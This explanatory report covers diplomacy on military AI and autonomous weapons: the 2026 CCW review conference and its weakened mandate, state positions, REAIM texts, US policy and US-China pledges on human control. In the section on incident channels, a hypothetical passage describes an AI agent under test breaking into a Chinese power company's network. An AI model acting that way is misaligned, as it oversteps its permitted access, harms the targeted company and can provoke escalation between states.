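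Türkiye accepted the text only after putting a long statement on record. Türkiye said that the text created no new obligations, that "must" referred only to duties a state already had, and that the group's work should not become a step towards a treaty. All the members accepted the text, but the agreement was narrower than it looked because at least one of them understood the text to change nothing.

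### How many states want a treaty

| When | Number of states | What they supported |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 42 | Treating the draft as a sufficient basis for negotiations |
| August 2026 | More than 70 | Moving to negotiations based on the draft |
| October 2026 | 50 | A strict mandate to negotiate during 2027 |
| Autumn 2026 | 163 | A UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons |
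| November 2026 | 98 | A legally binding instrument, or openness to one |

The first figure comes from a joint statement that Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025) describes and sharing4good's *Cross-regional group of states ready to start treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* quotes. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, published the August figure. Only 66 of the states in that figure were CCW members. The October figure comes from a Guardian report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026).

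These numbers measure different things, so they do not show that support more than doubled in a year. The count of 98 in Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* is the broadest of the four that concern a treaty, because it includes states that were only open to negotiating one. If all 98 were CCW members, they would make up 77 percent of the membership, well over a two-thirds majority, but the CCW does not hold such votes.

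The General Assembly decides by vote, and its resolutions are not binding, which makes them easier to support. The figure of 163 comes from Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. Support was already about as wide in December 2024, when a similar resolution passed by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions and Belarus, North Korea and Russia opposed. Any CCW member can block a decision in Geneva, so Russia, which is a member, could have blocked one there alone.

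### The November conference

The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November with a request from António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, for a legally binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions". Russia blocked the agenda on the first day in a dispute over the European Union's right to speak. Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, told Deen that the conference never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure and worked informally all week.

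*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the fullest account of what followed. Løvold works for Lex International, a Geneva group that favours a treaty, and some of the drafting took place in private. The table follows his account of how the proposed mandate changed.

| Time | Proposed task |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
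| Thursday evening | The same, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate" and "instrument" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | Negotiate an instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument, "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
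| Saturday, by 3:30 | Elaborate an instrument |

A clear majority had supported the first version, and about a dozen states wanted to finish within one year. They made one concession after another because they feared getting nothing. "We cannot leave the table with empty hands," said Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, according to The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026).

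Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and delegates heard that the head of its delegation had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. Rauf also says that "prohibitions and restrictions" was removed at Russia's insistence. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reports that Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, said some countries had objected to "negotiate", without naming them. The United States had helped to weaken the earlier drafts, but accounts of the last hours focus on Russia.

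Early reports of the outcome conflicted. Almost two hours before the conference was due to close on Friday, with the main bargaining still to come, EconoTimes' *U.N. Weapons Talks Close With Lethal-AI Mandate Still Unclear* (2026) reported that it had ended. Later headlines described the same decision as anything from a "collapse" to an open path towards a pact. A summary in Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) overstated the outcome by mentioning a commitment to develop regulations by 2028. According to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the members will choose between a binding protocol and a non-binding framework only after the drafting.

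### Why "elaborate" matters

The word "elaborate" in the mandate commits members to developing a document, so a government can take part without accepting that a treaty is the goal. A mandate to negotiate a protocol would have committed them to bargaining over the text of a binding agreement. Russia or the United States could still have refused the result, but only by publicly rejecting a finished treaty.

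The most damaging change in Geneva, however, was probably the loss of the word "protocol", because the verb in a mandate matters less than the noun that follows it. In 2019 the General Assembly, on a Russian proposal, set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime. The committee produced a binding treaty, which the Assembly adopted in 2024. Its mandate had specified a convention, while the CCW's new one specifies only "an instrument", which could turn out to be a set of guidelines.

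Dropping "prohibitions and restrictions" left the mandate without any agreed content. States can still propose prohibitions, and Thöni expects the talks to settle which weapons to forbid and which to regulate. But a state that wants the document only to restate existing law can now say the mandate requires nothing more.

The result is a small step forward. The expert group must now draft a whole instrument instead of elements for one, but it has gained no new way to overcome an objection. Thöni and the Swiss foreign ministry call the result a "significant step forward", while the ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate".

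The new timetable is also slow. Guterres had wanted a treaty by 2026. A CCW protocol takes effect six months after 20 states accept it, so even one adopted at the end of 2028 could not take effect before mid-2029. One estimate is that a new weapon in Ukraine keeps its advantage for two or three months. At that rate, armies could go through at least ten generations of new weapons by mid-2029.

### What the opponents want

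Russia says the law of war already applies fully to weapons that use AI, and it sees no convincing reason for new restrictions. It accepts that people must keep control but wants each state to decide how. It also argues that autonomous weapons could reduce harm to civilians. Russia has probably used weapons in Ukraine that choose their own targets, so a treaty could restrict weapons it already has.

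The United States prefers voluntary norms and would largely leave controls to individual states. In September its delegate called for several more years of expert work, with subgroups on legal and technical questions, because the technology and military practice were changing fast. The delegate suggested that states tell each other how they apply the law, which would build some confidence without a treaty. The Pentagon's plans for autonomous warfare also give the United States a practical reason to avoid rules that other countries would help write.

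Israel also opposes binding rules. In earlier rounds it argued that existing law was enough and that autonomous weapons might help armies obey it.

India worries that a treaty could stigmatise a new technology and hold back legitimate research, including for civilian uses. It points out that states face different threats, and it wants the expert group to keep deliberating and to compare how governments carry out the principles they have already agreed. Lex International counts India among the main opponents of negotiations.

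China's position is less clear. In September its delegate supported developing rules within the CCW but asked only for a mandate acceptable to everyone. In a 2022 working paper, China proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. It defined these as weapons that, among other things, nobody can switch off and that learn in ways people do not expect. Few armies would want such weapons, so China could accept such a ban and still build nearly everything it plans to.

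### What the supporters want

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a treaty. They and most other governments at the conference hold that the laws of war were not designed for machines that decide what to attack. Austria fears that without common rules, each country will interpret those laws in its own way. An Irish-led plan called for 25 days of negotiations in 2027, almost as many days as the expert group had met in the previous three years.

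States with less advanced forces have a further reason to want restraint. Nigeria's defence minister, General Christopher Musa, said that the weapons were becoming easier to obtain and would affect far more than a few advanced countries, but that states needed assurance that restraint would not harm their security, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026). This need for assurance reflects the security dilemma, and a promise without verification would not meet it.

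In August, the Red Cross and the United Nations jointly called for binding rules and warned that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line", according to The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026). Campaigners agree and are angrier about the delay. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute accused opponents of such rules of acting for "tech bosses and arms profiteers". Companies profit from these weapons, but Russia, Israel and the United States also have military reasons to keep them.

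### Whether existing law is enough

The law of war already forbids attacks on civilians, attacks that cannot distinguish civilians from fighters, and disproportionate attacks. These rules apply to the people who use a weapon, however advanced it is. An army would break these rules today if its drones could not tell a bus from a tank and it released them into a busy town.

In a harder case, an officer sends a drone to search 20 square kilometres for two hours and attack any armoured vehicle it finds. The area may be empty at launch and full of refugees an hour later, and if the drone has no radio link, nobody can call it off. The law requires the officer to take precautions but does not specify how large the area may be, how long the search may last, or how well the officer must understand the software.

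The opponents' own statements weaken their argument, because they show that "existing law" is partly unclear and differs from country to country. The American delegate said in September that the expert group needed more time to work out how existing rules apply to autonomous weapons. Türkiye denied that all states have the same duties, because it has not joined a 1977 treaty that requires legal reviews of new weapons. The United States has not joined that treaty either.

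Non-binding guidance could fill some of these gaps if states followed it. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would need a treaty, because existing law does not forbid using an accurate machine to attack enemy soldiers. Russia claims that such weapons would spare civilians. That may prove true of some, but there is little public evidence for it. A treaty in two parts could allow the types that did spare civilians.

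### Whether it is too early for definitions

In September, Russia, the United States, India and Israel all let the description of an autonomous weapon pass. That makes it much less convincing for governments to say, as they could for years, that no one knows what a treaty would cover. The American delegate praised the description as flexible and clear. It is based on capability and mentions no particular technology, so new software should not quickly make it obsolete.

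Negotiators would still need a second definition, for the weapons they want to ban. The CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers shows that states can ban a weapon before armies use it widely. That protocol covers only lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, so armies could keep lasers for measuring distances and guiding bombs. Defining the weapon by its purpose worked because a blinding laser has one recognisable purpose. The same test would be easy to evade with autonomous weapons, because the owner of a drone that can hunt people could say it was designed to hunt tanks.

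India is right that the technology is changing fast, but waiting also has a drawback, because armies have more reason to resist a ban once they have bought a weapon, trained with it and come to rely on it.

### A treaty without the major powers

A treaty without the United States, Russia and China would do little to restrain the competition between them. Their neighbours would also hesitate to join, as the withdrawals from the landmine treaty suggest.

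Supporters reply that a treaty can influence countries that never join, for example through customary law, the unwritten rules that arise when most states follow a practice because they believe the law requires it. Customary rules normally bind every state, but a state that objects consistently while a rule is forming can escape it. Türkiye protected itself this way when it said that accepting the September text did not mean recognising its contents as customary law. Russia and the United States could do the same, so a treaty would probably put more political than legal pressure on them.

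Members of a treaty could also stop selling parts to countries outside it. This would have limited effect while the United States stayed out, because American companies make many of the parts that run AI in Russian drones.

A treaty without the major powers would be more useful against the spread of autonomous weapons to smaller armies and armed groups, a danger that the 2015 open letter compared to the spread of the Kalashnikov. If 98 countries agreed not to make, buy or transfer autonomous weapons that target people, fewer manufacturers would build them for export, and governments would have a common basis for prosecuting smugglers. Such a treaty would not address the rivalry between the United States and China.

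### Taking the talks elsewhere

States could negotiate a treaty without the consensus rule. Willing states could hold their own talks, as they did when Canada organized negotiations on landmines and Norway on cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs. Norway began its talks, known as the Oslo Process, in February 2007 after the CCW failed to agree on cluster munitions, and more than 100 states adopted a ban in May 2008. The General Assembly could also start negotiations by majority vote, as it did for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons.

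Panama has suggested a third possibility within the CCW. Article 8 of the convention lets a majority of members call a conference to consider a new protocol, which would get round a veto on starting talks. The conference would probably still have to adopt the protocol by consensus, so a single state could block it at that stage.

Outside the CCW, supporters could restore everything they gave up on the last night in Geneva and probably finish negotiating within two years. They could also include the Red Cross's proposed ban on weapons that target people, which has almost no chance of passing by consensus.

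The main drawback of a new forum would be losing the countries that matter most to the arms race. Neither Russia nor Ukraine joined the cluster munitions ban, and both have used these weapons in their war, including some that the United States supplied to Ukraine. No nuclear-armed state has joined the nuclear ban. A new forum could copy the September description of an autonomous weapon, but the major powers' agreement to it would not carry over. India also warns that two sets of rules could develop side by side, which would let governments choose the weaker one.

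Some supporters of a treaty want to keep the talks in the CCW. South Africa called for a negotiating mandate in September but cautioned against moving the talks, and Switzerland wants a binding instrument within the CCW. A new process would therefore start with fewer than the 98 states on the campaigners' list. Løvold thinks states serious about binding rules must now go elsewhere, while Rauf expects the decision to leave to depend on what the CCW produces by 2028.

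A group of states could draft a treaty outside the CCW while still attending its meetings, and adopt their own text if the expert group fails. Russia has called discussion in other forums "counterproductive", so the prospect of a treaty it cannot veto may give it a reason to compromise. That prospect will put pressure on Russia only if countries such as South Africa are prepared to adopt the treaty.

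## Voluntary commitments: the summits, the US declaration and the US-China nuclear statement

The Geneva talks cannot produce a protocol that takes effect before mid-2029. For now, the only international limits written for military AI are voluntary commitments, which a state can drop without breaking the law. The table lists the main ones. REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain) is a series of summits that the Netherlands and South Korea began in 2023.

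| Commitment | Date | States that endorsed it | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM Call to Action, The Hague | February 2023 | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| US Political Declaration | November 2023 | 47, rising to 54 by March 2024 | Yes | No |
| REAIM Blueprint for Action, Seoul | September 2024 | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| Biden–Xi nuclear statement, Lima | November 2024 | 2 | Yes | Yes |
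| REAIM Pathways to Action, A Coruña | February 2026 | 35 at the summit, later 45 | No | No |

The United States and China, the two countries that matter most to an AI arms race, have become less involved in the large summits. Since 2024 they have made most of their promises on military AI to each other, and these promises have been less detailed.

### The REAIM summits

In The Hague, governments agreed that people remain responsible for what military AI does and encouraged each other to write national policies for it. The Seoul text added that people should keep control of decisions about nuclear weapons. The text from A Coruña, Spain (REAIM, 2026), is the most practical of the three. It recommends that militaries test AI systems before using them, train their operators, review the legality of new weapons, and appoint an official responsible for military AI.

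Unlike the Geneva talks, REAIM also covers decision-support systems, which "should support, not replace, the exercise of human judgement". It also recommends keeping audit trails and reporting incidents. Outsiders would need records like these to judge Maven. But the A Coruña text sets no deadline, no minimum time for reviewing a target and no duty to publish anything. States would share information only where "consistent with national security".

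Only 35 of the 85 countries at the summit endorsed the text on the day, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. Three weeks later the number had reached 40, and an undated list in Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) has 45 countries. Britain, France and Pakistan are the only nuclear-armed states among them. Ukraine endorsed the text even though it is fighting a war with drones. Russia, India and Israel are not on the list, nor are Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, four of the five countries that recently left the landmine treaty.

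*US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (Waldersee, 2026) reports that, according to several delegates, tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitate to sign. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (RSIS, 2026), a commentary from a research school in Singapore, adds that the summit took place months later than planned and lost momentum. Governments that depend on American protection also had a reason not to sign a declaration the United States had declined, which may explain why Poland and the Baltic states did not sign.

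China's delegate praised the use of military AI in peacekeeping and humanitarian aid and promised to work with other countries on governing it, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. A reporter for the Beijing Daily attributed the American refusal to a reluctance to sign "binding international rules", although this text had no legal force. The refusal is more revealing because a government could have endorsed the recommendations and continued all its weapons programmes.

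RSIS found that the A Coruña text included only two of the five main recommendations from REAIM's own expert commission. States left out a binding agreement on human control of nuclear weapons, a permanent forum for talks, and a network of experts to help countries with less experience. The summit ended without any sign of whether there would be a fourth.

No government is known to have cancelled or redesigned a weapon because of a REAIM text. The summits' clearest effect has been in diplomacy, where the Netherlands and South Korea took the same ideas to the UN General Assembly.

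### The US declaration

The United States presented its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy at the summit in The Hague and issued the final version nine months later. *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries* (Vergun, 2023) reports that 47 states had endorsed it by then. Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024) reports that 54 had done so by the following March, when 60 countries attended the first meeting and the endorsing states planned three working groups. Neither China nor Russia joined the declaration.

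The declaration has ten measures. It says senior officials should oversee the uses with the most serious consequences, including weapons. Militaries should test each system for a defined set of uses, teach its users about automation bias, and be able to switch it off if it behaves in unintended ways. The text, reproduced in the Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, also calls for "a responsible human chain of command and control". Its endorsers accept that people interpret "artificial intelligence" and "autonomy" differently, so two states can endorse the same measure and apply it to different weapons.

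The first version of the US declaration, presented in The Hague, also committed states to human control over nuclear weapons, but the final version omits this commitment.

### Directive 3000.09

Much of the declaration repeats what the Pentagon already required of itself. Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, dates from 2012, and the department revised it in January 2023, a month before the summit in The Hague. The directive's central rule is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

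The directive does not require a person to approve every attack, though people often read it that way. An officer who sends out a drone to find and destroy tanks in a given area could satisfy the rule by understanding how the drone works, where it will search and what else it might find there. The directive does not prohibit any type of autonomous weapon outright.

It does require extra approval for a new autonomous weapon, from three of the Pentagon's most senior officials before formal development starts and from a similar group before forces use it. The officials must be satisfied, for example, that the weapon will work against an enemy who adapts, and that it will stop or ask for instructions if it cannot complete an attack as its commander intended. Some weapons are exempt, including defences that shoot down missiles and rockets under an operator's supervision. The deputy defense secretary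 can waive the reviews when there is an urgent military need.

The directive formally constrains the department and is more specific than anything in the REAIM texts, but the department wrote it and can change it. Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 created a board that can waive any requirement not in statute, presumably including these reviews. The department must tell Congress within 30 days if it changes the directive, so a repeal would probably become public.

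The standing of the Political Declaration under President Trump is less clear. A government can stop following a declaration of this kind without withdrawing from it. The administration has declined to endorse the newest REAIM text, and it told the UN Security Council that it rejected centralised international control of AI. But in Geneva it still prefers voluntary norms to a treaty, and the declaration is the most detailed set the United States has written.

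The declaration therefore probably changed little in the United States. It could have had more effect in countries that had no policy on military AI and used the ten measures as a starting point. Confirming this would require checking each country's practice, since an endorsement alone does not show that a military has changed its testing.

### The General Assembly's resolutions

In December 2024 the General Assembly adopted Resolution 79/239, on AI in the military domain and its implications for peace and security, by 159 votes to 2, with 5 abstentions. Russia and North Korea voted against. The resolution affirmed that international law applies to military AI from design to use, and it asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. A second resolution, 80/58, followed in 2025 and called for three days of informal discussions in Geneva in June 2026. Both resolutions cover military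 AI in general, and the Assembly votes separately on autonomous weapons.

Resolution 80/23, also from 2025, concerns the risks of using AI in the command of nuclear weapons. More than 100 states voted for it, but RSIS notes that every nuclear-armed state voted against it or abstained. Neither the United States nor China, therefore, supported it, a year after their joint statement on the same subject. RSIS attributes the votes to the nuclear powers' dislike of any outside conditions on their arsenals. The United States and China evidently felt safer making a promise in their own words to a rival of similar standing than accepting a rule that more than 100 other countries had helped to write.

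The resolutions have given states without advanced militaries a place to discuss the subject and have produced a public record of governments' views, but they have not required any military to change a programme.

### The nuclear statement of November 2024

President Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) records that both men saw a need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also agreed that countries should develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner", without defining either word. An American official said the two countries had never made the nuclear statement before, according to a briefing transcript published by the American Presidency Project.

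This was already US policy, and the United States had made a similar commitment with Britain and France in 2022. Three weeks before the Lima meeting, Biden had issued a memorandum on AI in national security. *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security* (Liang, 2024) describes the administration's position as keeping a person "in the loop" for both informing and executing decisions on nuclear use. China made the larger concession, at least diplomatically. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* reports that China had resisted a public declaration until then, and had reportedly been unwilling for months to discuss nuclear arms at all.

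The joint statement is narrower than the American policy because it covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the information on which that decision is based. Under the wording agreed in Lima, either country could give software the job Stanislav Petrov did in 1983, judging whether a missile warning was real, and still keep its promise.

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said the US-China statement did not stem from fear that either country was close to handing control of nuclear weapons to AI, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024). He called it "a good place to start". Its main value is that a later government in either country would have to break a public promise if it wanted to automate the decision to use nuclear weapons.

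### Why the nuclear pledge was easier

Sullivan's remark explains much of this. Neither government had to cancel a programme, so they gave up almost nothing by making the promise. They would give up much more by limiting autonomous drones, because the Pentagon has asked for tens of billions of dollars to buy unmanned systems and the PLA wants to control them in large groups.

Neither country can inspect the other's command software, but each also has its own reasons to keep the promise, even if it suspects the other of cheating. A leader who lets a machine launch nuclear weapons risks destroying his own country through a false alarm, and gives up the most important power he has. The United States could still retaliate from its submarines after a surprise attack, so it gains little from launching a few seconds sooner.

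The incentives are reversed for conventional weapons. An army that requires human approval may lose engagements to a less careful enemy, and a drone's mistake does not threaten the country that sent it.

The nuclear pledge was also easy to write because it concerned two governments and one rare decision already reserved for a few top leaders. A rule for conventional weapons would have to cover thousands of officers and many kinds of attack, and specify whether a person who approves a search area has approved each target in it.

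The nuclear commitment is not completely secure, though, because a country with a small arsenal that fears losing it in a first strike has more reason to automate. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, which could pass the authority to launch to a small crew in a bunker if sensors indicated that a nuclear attack had cut off the leadership, but its designers still left the last step to the crew.

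### Talks between Washington and Beijing since 2024

Trump took up the subject again when he visited Beijing in May 2026, and the two governments agreed to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". The Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* interprets this phrase as a Chinese attempt to describe the whole relationship, including trade and politics, not just the military balance. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) argues that the visit made the two countries' dealings on AI more pragmatic.

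Xi's visit to Washington in September had more definite results. Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* that the two governments had agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, and sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. Neither government published details of how the channel would work. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report.

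The two official accounts use different names for the technology. The White House said that both sides would call it "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese version, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes beside the American one, still uses "AI". The difference is harmless here, but it is a reason to be careful with agreements that only one side has described.

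The most far-reaching promise so far came when Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how this would work.

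| Meeting | What the leaders agreed should stay under human control | Source of the wording |
|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | White House readout |
| Washington, September 2026 | AI in general | Chinese readout |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Military decisions that use AI, especially major actions | An interview with Bessent |

The promises have become broader but less well documented. If Bessent's account is right, the Shenzhen understanding is the first between the two countries to cover conventional weapons. But it would forbid very little that either country is known to do. American commanders say that people made the final decisions even in the war with Iran, and a drone that picks out and kills three soldiers in a trench would presumably not count as a "major" military action.

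The understanding also did not lead the United States to support a treaty. On the day Trump and Xi met, American diplomats in Geneva were helping to weaken the mandate for talks on autonomous weapons. The understanding did not slow the competition in technology either. That same week, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, and Bessent said American AI laboratories had to keep their lead.

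The new dialogue was due to meet by the end of November. Public reports do not show whether it did, apart from the leaders' own meeting. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### Whether voluntary norms restrain or legitimise

Supporters of voluntary norms can point to their speed. The United States finished its declaration in nine months, while the Geneva talks have gone on since 2014 without leading to a negotiation. The REAIM summits also include companies, which build much of the software. Voluntary steps sometimes lead to law. The United States stopped exporting anti-personnel mines in 1992, other countries adopted similar bans, and in 1997 most of the world's governments agreed on a treaty, although the United States never joined it.

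The case against voluntary commitments is that they make the build-up look respectable. The A Coruña text opens by stating that military AI "can and should contribute to international peace and security". According to the unofficial copy in AGORA's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy*, the American declaration similarly opens by accepting that more states are developing these capabilities and that their use "can and should be ethical". Both texts concern how to acquire and use military AI well, and neither raises the possibility of having less of it. A government can therefore describe almost any new weapon as responsible. The Pentagon announced Replicator between the first and final versions of the American declaration.

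Many supporters see no contradiction between developing military AI quickly and accepting rules on its use. A law journal note, *United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence*, treats the race for military advantage as a reason rules are urgent. Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, told Reuters in A Coruña that developing AI quickly and using it responsibly "go hand-in-hand".

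The evidence for the critics' strongest claim is weak. The Pentagon wanted drones because of China and Ukraine, and the PLA's programme is older than any of these texts. Neither effort would likely be much smaller if nobody had signed anything. The critics' complaint about delay is stronger. In Geneva the United States offers voluntary norms as an alternative to a treaty, so having such norms strengthens its argument for refusing one. This drawback would be acceptable if the norms clearly changed what armies do, but so far the public evidence consists mostly of more meetings and texts.

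One way to find out whether these commitments change what governments do would be to ask endorsing governments for a short yearly report on which systems they reviewed, how many they rejected or changed, and why. They could leave out secret details. A country that had endorsed three texts but never changed a system would then be expected to explain why.

### Hotlines and incident rules

In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) argues that the new US-China arrangements should be judged as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that help rivals communicate and understand each other better. They are not arms control, because they limit no weapons and include no verification. They are meant to prevent a war that neither side wants, and they can do this while both sides continue to arm.

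The best-known example is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how slowly their messages travelled. A less famous example is a 1972 agreement between the American and Soviet navies, whose warships used to harass each other and sometimes collided. The navies promised not to simulate attacks on each other's ships and to signal before dangerous manoeuvres, and their officers met every year to review incidents. The agreement did not change the size of either fleet. It worked partly because each captain could see at once whether the other was following the rules.

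Similar rules could suit unmanned ships and aircraft. The two countries might agree on a signal showing that a vessel has no crew, a distance it must keep, and a way to contact the people responsible for it. At present, a captain who sees an unmanned boat turn towards his ship cannot tell whether someone ordered the turn, the software made a mistake, or an attack has begun.

An incident channel would help most when one side can explain an event that the other is about to misread. Suppose an AI agent that an American company is testing breaks into the network of a Chinese power company. China's government might take this for an attack by the American military. An early message explaining the accident, with technical details that Chinese engineers could check, would give the government a reason to wait. In the spring of 2026, a chatbot's false report nearly led American forces to intercept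 a Chinese-flagged ship. A channel could have given the United States a way to ask China about the cargo first.

A channel is useful only if someone answers it. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the US defense secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, but China refused. A government may also lie about an incident, or report so many trivial ones that the other side stops paying attention. The two countries still need to agree on what they will report, how soon, and which office must reply at any hour.

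The confidence-building measures listed in the A Coruña text include joint exercises, visits to research centres and shared policies for legal reviews. These would reveal far less than inspecting weapons would. The United States could give China its procedure for testing an autonomous drone without handing over the drone's software or test results, though China would then know only what the Americans say they do. Unofficial talks can prepare some of these measures. UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, highlights a dialogue on AI and international security between experts at Tsinghua University in Beijing and the Brookings Institution in Washington.

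All such measures work at human speed. If two groups of autonomous weapons began to fire at each other, the exchange could be over before anyone picked up a telephone. A call could still stop the next step if a person, not a machine, had to order it. The vague promise made in Shenzhen and a working hotline might therefore do more good together than either would alone, because there would be time to call if both armies really did wait for a human decision before any major attack.
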